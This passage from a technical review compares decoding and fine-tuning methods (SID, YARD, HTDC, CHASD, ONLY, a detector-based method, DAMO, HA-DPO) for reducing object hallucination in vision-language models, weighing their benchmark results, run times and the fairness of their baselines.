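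They also ran a useful control for uncertainty noise, keeping the same number of image tokens but choosing them differently. These are greedy results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Image tokens in the weakened run | POPE random | POPE adversarial | CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weakened run | 88.8 | 79.3 | 49.6 |
| Chosen at random | 88.4 | 80.9 | 48.6 |
| Least attended (SID) | 89.3 | 83.3 | 44.2 |

A random choice does about as well as VCD, with a similar small loss on the easy questions. The rest of the gain comes from ranking by attention, so the content of SID's weakened run matters. That content is still somewhat noisy, since SID changed some correct answers on CONCOR to wrong ones.

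### YARD: one trunk, two branches

SID's weakened run repeats layers that the clean run has already computed. *YARD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes the early layers once and then splits the run into two branches. In LLaVA-1.5, the split comes after layer 10 of 32. The clean branch keeps all the tokens, while the other keeps the text but replaces all 576 image tokens with a single register token.

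In vision encoders, a few image tokens, usually from empty patches such as sky, take on abnormally large values and carry information about the whole picture. YARD adds an extra token, called a register token, to the encoder and moves these large values into it. The register token then holds a rough summary of the scene, with no reliable detail about any one place. For the dog on the lawn, the weakened branch should still receive something like "a dog outdoors on grass", which is enough for it to guess that there is a frisbee but not to check whether the image shows one.

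The text tokens have passed through ten layers with the full picture by then, so the weakened branch isn't blind even without the register token. Chen and colleagues chose the split by looking at where text tokens attend. In the early layers their attention is scattered, and around layer 10 it settles on the relevant objects. The choice matters a good deal:

| Version | POPE accuracy | Captions with a hallucinated object |
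|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 83.9 | 27.0% |
| Split after layer 1 | 84.5 | 22.9% |
| Split after layer 10 | 86.1 | 19.7% |
| Split after layer 10, no register token | 85.1 | 21.7% |
| Split after layer 25 | 83.2 | 25.0% |

A late split loses the whole gain on POPE. For other models the developers split at a third of the depth, so users don't have to search for a split point, but the rule may not hold for the next model. The register token contributes less. It gains two points on Object HalBench, a caption test that normally has 300 pictures, so the gain amounts to about six captions.

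YARD took 3.2 seconds per answer, compared with 2.6 for ordinary decoding, 4.3 for ICD and 5.1 for VCD. Sharing ten layers can't explain all of the time saved over ICD and VCD. The other 22 layers still run twice, which should add about 69 per cent to the ordinary decoding time if the branches run one after the other. YARD added only 23 per cent, which suggests that the program ran the branches as a batch, and batching would speed up VCD too.

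A busy server would benefit from YARD in any case. The weakened branch stores keys and values for about 185 tokens in 22 layers, which adds only 17 per cent to a captioning request's cache. By the earlier estimate, a GPU with room for 150 ordinary requests could hold about 130 with YARD and 75 with VCD.

Chen and colleagues tested for uncertainty noise by subtracting the weakened logits directly from the clean ones, without the extra weight that VCD's formula gives to the clean run. If the weakened logits contained mostly errors, this should do little harm. The share of captions with a hallucination rose from 19.7 to 21.0 per cent for YARD and from 23.0 to 28.7 per cent for a noisy picture. The weakened and clean branches had the same most likely token 71 per cent of the time with YARD and 92 per cent of the time with a noisy picture, which fits the earlier evidence that Gaussian noise removes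 too little.

YARD also helped newer models. It raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE from 89.8 to 93.6 per cent. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked POPE's labels and found about 5.5 per cent of them wrong, so a model that answered every question truthfully would score at most about 94.5 per cent, and less if its answers to some of the ambiguous questions differed from the labels. Some of the last few points may therefore come from agreeing with wrong labels. On captions, the same model improved only from 8.7 to 7.5 per cent.

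### Skipping the second run without changing the answer

Most tokens in a caption are easy to predict. After "The picture shows a dog lying on the", a second run has little to correct until the next noun. VCD computes the second run even where it cannot have any effect.

When only one token survives the plausibility cut-off, the contrast can't change the outcome. At beta = 0.1, this is always the case once the leading token's clean probability exceeds about 91 per cent. A program can therefore apply the cut-off to the clean scores first and start the second run only if at least two tokens remain. This needs no new setting and works with both greedy decoding and sampling.

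Skipping the distorted run when it cannot change the answer could save a lot of computation on yes-or-no questions, because the cut-off already rules out any change to more than half of LLaVA-1.5's yes answers on POPE. In a caption, the distorted branch must process the words it skipped before it can contribute again. It can do so in one pass, which for a single user takes hardly longer than processing one word. However, the GPU can no longer process the two runs as one batch, because the program needs the clean scores to decide whether the distorted run is necessary.

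### HTDC: a second opinion when the layers disagree

Two recent methods skip far more than this, but they miss some corrections as a result. *HTDC* (Liu, 2026) applies its correction only when token probabilities waver between layers. It uses the logit lens to read provisional scores from several late layers and converts them into probabilities for a small set of likely tokens. It then compares each change between layers with a running average of the earlier changes. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7, the changes agree, but if it rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then falls to 0.4, they go in opposite directions and HTDC counts this as hesitation.

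The hesitation score becomes a weight w between 0 and 1. Below a threshold, the ordinary answer stands. Above it, the program makes two more runs, one with a weakened picture and one with a question stripped of its content but not of its answer format:

final score = clean + w × [λ₁ × (clean − weakened picture) + λ₂ × (clean − emptied question)]

On MME, HTDC triggered at 5.3 per cent of steps, so it needed about 1.11 runs per token. It took 71.08 milliseconds per token, 17 per cent more than the 60.77 that ordinary decoding took. The paper's figure of 168.80 milliseconds for VCD is a poor basis for comparison, because VCD's two runs shouldn't take 2.8 times as long as one. VCD scored 7.1 on MM-Vet in this paper, whereas Wan's and Huo's groups both measured about 30, so something was probably wrong with the paper's installation of VCD.

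Liu compared HTDC with greedy decoding on POPE. For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on the MSCOCO questions hardly changed, and on the popular set it fell from 88.6 to 87.3 per cent. The large gains came on GQA, where the adversarial set rose from 68.3 to 74.3. Accuracy and F1 together determine how often the model said yes to each kind of object, and from these shares follows the sensitivity d′:

| GQA questions | Yes to present objects: greedy / HTDC | Yes to absent objects: greedy / HTDC | d′: greedy / HTDC |
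|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.6% / 94.4% | 24.0% / 16.1% | 2.69 / 2.58 |
| Popular | 97.6% / 94.2% | 48.6% / 35.3% | 2.01 / 1.95 |
| Adversarial | 97.6% / 94.5% | 60.9% / 45.9% | 1.70 / 1.70 |

The model answered yes less often but became no better at recognising what was there. This was an improvement, because it had answered yes far too often on these pictures, but subtracting a constant from the score for "yes" would probably have achieved as much in a single run. These results also imply that HTDC changed at least 9 per cent of the adversarial answers, so it must have triggered on at least that many questions. The 5.3 per cent from MME therefore isn't a safe estimate of the extra computation elsewhere.

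In HTDC's ablations, removing the run with the weakened picture raised the POPE score slightly, from 86.9 to 87.3 per cent, and left the captions as good as before. Removing the run with the emptied question raised the share of captions with a hallucination from 11.6 to 18.2 per cent, the same as in ordinary decoding. Liu calls the picture run indispensable for captions because, when used alone, it makes them name more of the real objects. But the reduction in hallucinations comes entirely from the other run, which keeps the picture intact. A user could try dropping the picture run to save half of the extra computation.

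Part of the caption gain may also come from mentioning fewer objects. The share of real objects mentioned fell from 61.9 to 58.2 per cent on LLaVA-1.5. On Qwen3-VL it fell from 46.8 to 39.4 per cent, while the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 21.6 to 4.4 per cent.

HTDC has more settings than VCD: the layers to read, the number of tokens to follow, the threshold, and the strengths of the two contrasts. Liu tuned them on separate validation data and expects the best threshold to differ slightly between model families.

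### CHASD: a gate on the model's confidence

CHASD uses a simpler trigger and starts the second run only when the most likely token has a probability below 0.5. It then adds Gaussian noise only to the tenth of the picture that the last layer attends to most, and subtracts the resulting output as VCD does. For the word "frisbee", the noise would fall on whatever patch of grass the model was attending to.

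This trigger is badly suited to yes-or-no questions. If "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, one of them has at least half, so the gate stays shut on the token that decides the answer. Yet Huang and colleagues report that CHASD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial MSCOCO questions from 76.7 to 83.2 per cent. A low baseline may explain the gain. Their figure for greedy decoding is well below the 79.3 per cent that Huo's group measured, and Yin, Si and Wang got 83.6 per cent from greedy decoding alone. CHASD also applies the plausibility cut-off at every step, whether or not the gate opens. So the gain may have little to do with the contrast.

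CHASD's speed is also puzzling. It took 1,069 seconds on these questions, about the same as VCD and 1.9 times as long as ordinary decoding. Huang and colleagues don't report the share of tokens that trigger, but they estimate the number of runs per token as one plus that share, and by that formula the gate would have opened on 90 per cent of tokens. More likely, much of the time goes into reading attention weights, which the published procedure does at every step. They do say that the gate saves over half the time compared with triggering on every token.

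Long captions are a further problem because the noise moves with the model's attention. Each trigger produces a new image, and the model has to process that image and all the text again. HTDC can in principle keep one weakened image for the whole caption and process only the words it has not yet processed with that image.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such a gate lets a hallucinated word through unchecked when the model gives it a high probability. Above 91 per cent, this loses no corrections, because VCD with the usual cut-off couldn't have corrected the word either. Between 50 and 91 per cent, CHASD misses corrections that VCD could still make. HTDC's trigger doesn't depend on the final probability, so it could catch some of these cases, but it would miss a word favoured by a habit so strong that every layer moves steadily towards that word. Neither paper reports how many hallucinations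 its trigger let through, though they would be easy to count on labelled data.

### ONLY: a second set of scores from one layer

Wan and colleagues, whose timings of VCD appear above, proposed ONLY to avoid the second run. It computes a text-heavy prediction from a single layer of the ordinary run. It uses entropy to measure how widely each attention head in that layer spreads its attention over the text tokens and over the image tokens. It then divides the text entropy by the image entropy and switches off every head whose ratio is below the layer's average. Finally, it feeds the output of the remaining heads into the last layer, which produces a second set of logits.

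This requires one extra attention calculation and one more pass through the end of the last layer. Generating a caption took 3.70 seconds instead of 3.47, and memory use hardly changed. Wan and colleagues got the best results from the model's first layer, but the other layers worked nearly as well.

ONLY's program adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the total reaches a threshold, it subtracts the text-heavy logits using VCD's formula with alpha = 1. Otherwise, it adds them to the clean logits with a weight of 3.

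That addition also sharpens the output distribution. When the two sets of logits are nearly the same, their sum is about four times the clean logits, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.25. In the mobile phone example, the wrong answer's probability would fall from 8.8 per cent to below 0.01 per cent. This drop comes from the scaling, not from the picture, and greedy decoding would have picked the right answer anyway.

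The paper compares ONLY with ordinary sampling, so its reported gains may overstate the advantage over greedy decoding. On POPE's random MSCOCO questions, ONLY raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.1 to 89.7 per cent. Using the addition without the subtraction gave about half of that gain, reaching 86.5 per cent. Measurements of greedy decoding on these questions range from 87.1 to 88.8 per cent, so ONLY may have a real advantage of one to three points. On the adversarial questions, ONLY reached 79.4 per cent, compared with 76.7 to 85.1 per cent for greedy decoding in other groups' tests.

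It is hard to say whether the choice of heads avoids uncertainty noise. Wan and colleagues also tried cruder ways of producing the text-heavy scores, which were nearly as accurate as ONLY. Averaged over POPE's three MSCOCO sets, accuracy was 80.4 per cent with sampling, 84.9 with ONLY, 84.3 with attention to the image set to zero, and 84.4 with attention to the text doubled. The entropy rule thus contributes about half a point, and most of the gain doesn't depend on which heads remain. The threshold is 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.4 for InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, though accuracy on LLaVA-1.5 changed by less than a point for thresholds between 0 and 0.4.

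### A trained detector in place of the second run

A classifier can also supply the scores to subtract. In *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, Fieback, Balar and colleagues (2025) had each model describe 5,000 MSCOCO pictures and used CHAIR to label the hallucinated objects. They trained a small classifier made of many decision trees to predict whether an object was hallucinated from the model's internal calculations, including the token's probability at each layer, the disagreement between earlier layers and the last one, and the spread of attention over the picture.

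During decoding, the classifier estimates the probability that a candidate token is a hallucination, and the program computes

final score = (1 + alpha) × log(token probability) − alpha × log(hallucination probability)

The multimodal model runs once per token, and the classifier is tiny by comparison. In principle, this method also addresses uncertainty noise most directly, because the subtracted scores come from labelled hallucinations rather than from a distorted input that may not provoke them.

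The detector is far from perfect, however. For LLaVA-1.5, its average precision over all possible thresholds was about 74 per cent. Guessing would give about 19 per cent, the share of hallucinated objects in the data. For InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, the detector's average precision was a little over 60 per cent. The logarithm also magnifies small errors when the estimated risk is low. With alpha = 1, a token with an estimated risk of 0.1 per cent gets 2.3 points more than one with a risk of 1 per cent, although both are almost certainly fine. A token with a risk of 10 per cent has the same advantage over a certain hallucination. The detector therefore has to estimate risk accurately even among safe words.

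Fieback and colleagues call the method training-free because the multimodal model stays unchanged, but each new model needs its own trained detector. The detector's training labels cover only MSCOCO's 80 object categories. The method still improved results on GQA, which suggests that the detector learned more than a list of objects. The comparison is again with sampling, specifically nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set threshold.

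### Correcting the model without a contrast

Some methods change the model's calculation directly. DAMO, which Liu included as a baseline, builds on the finding that hallucinations often occur with sudden changes in the late layers. It keeps a running average of the changes from layer to layer and uses it to smooth the changes in the late layers. It needs no second set of logits, so the model runs only once.

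Changing a model's internal states, as DAMO does, avoids the noise of a distorted input, but it can also make the model's answers worse. In Liu's tests on LLaVA-1.5, DAMO slightly reduced hallucinations in captions, from 18.2 to 17.4 per cent, and the captions named more real objects. But the model's score on MME's reasoning questions fell from 357.9 to 297.9, and Qwen3-VL's score on MM-Vet fell from 69.0 to 56.7.

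Retraining has no running cost at all. HA-DPO fine-tunes the model on pairs of descriptions so that it prefers the accurate one to the hallucinated one. Huo and colleagues compared it with SID on LLaVA-1.5, using greedy decoding throughout:

| Method | POPE | CHAIR_s | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 83.6 | 49.6 | 1,510.8 |
| HA-DPO | 85.4 | 44.7 | 1,522.3 |
| SID | 85.9 | 44.2 | 1,525.3 |
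| HA-DPO with SID | 86.2 | 43.8 | 1,532.7 |
| HA-DPO with VCD | 83.0 | 46.1 | 1,500.6 |

Fine-tuning achieves nearly all of SID's improvement without slowing later answers. Adding SID to the fine-tuned model gains little, and adding VCD undoes much of the benefit. For a service that will answer millions of questions with one model, a single training run may cost less than contrastive decoding on every answer. Training requires preference data and suitable hardware, and it must be repeated for each new model.

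### What the comparisons leave open

The time ratios below come from different tasks and GPUs, so each is best compared with VCD's ratio in the same test. The figures for SID, HTDC and CHASD come from yes-or-no questions, those for ONLY from captioning, and those for YARD from the LLaVA-1.5 comparison above.

| Method | Time relative to ordinary decoding | VCD in the same test | What a new model needs | Baseline in the developers' tests |
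|---|---|---|---|---|
| SID | 1.35 (Huo and colleagues), 2.16 (Huang and colleagues) | 1.83, 1.90 | Layer and share of tokens | Greedy and sampling |
| YARD | 1.23 | 1.96 | Register token, check of the split | Each model's default |
| HTDC | 1.17 | 2.78 | Trigger, layers and strengths | Greedy on yes-or-no questions |
| CHASD | 1.90 | 1.90 | Check of the gate and noise area | Greedy, with unusually low scores |
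| ONLY | 1.07 | 2.01 | Threshold | Sampling |

SID is the only one of the five that several other groups have tested, including against greedy decoding and simple controls, with the mixed results described above. The figures for the other four come from their developers. VCD looked just as good in its own paper, and its weaknesses became clear only when others compared it with greedy decoding, the cut-off alone and a constant shift towards "yes". These controls take little work for ONLY and HTDC, since their developers' ablations already suggest trying greedy decoding first for ONLY and subtracting a constant from "yes" first for HTDC.
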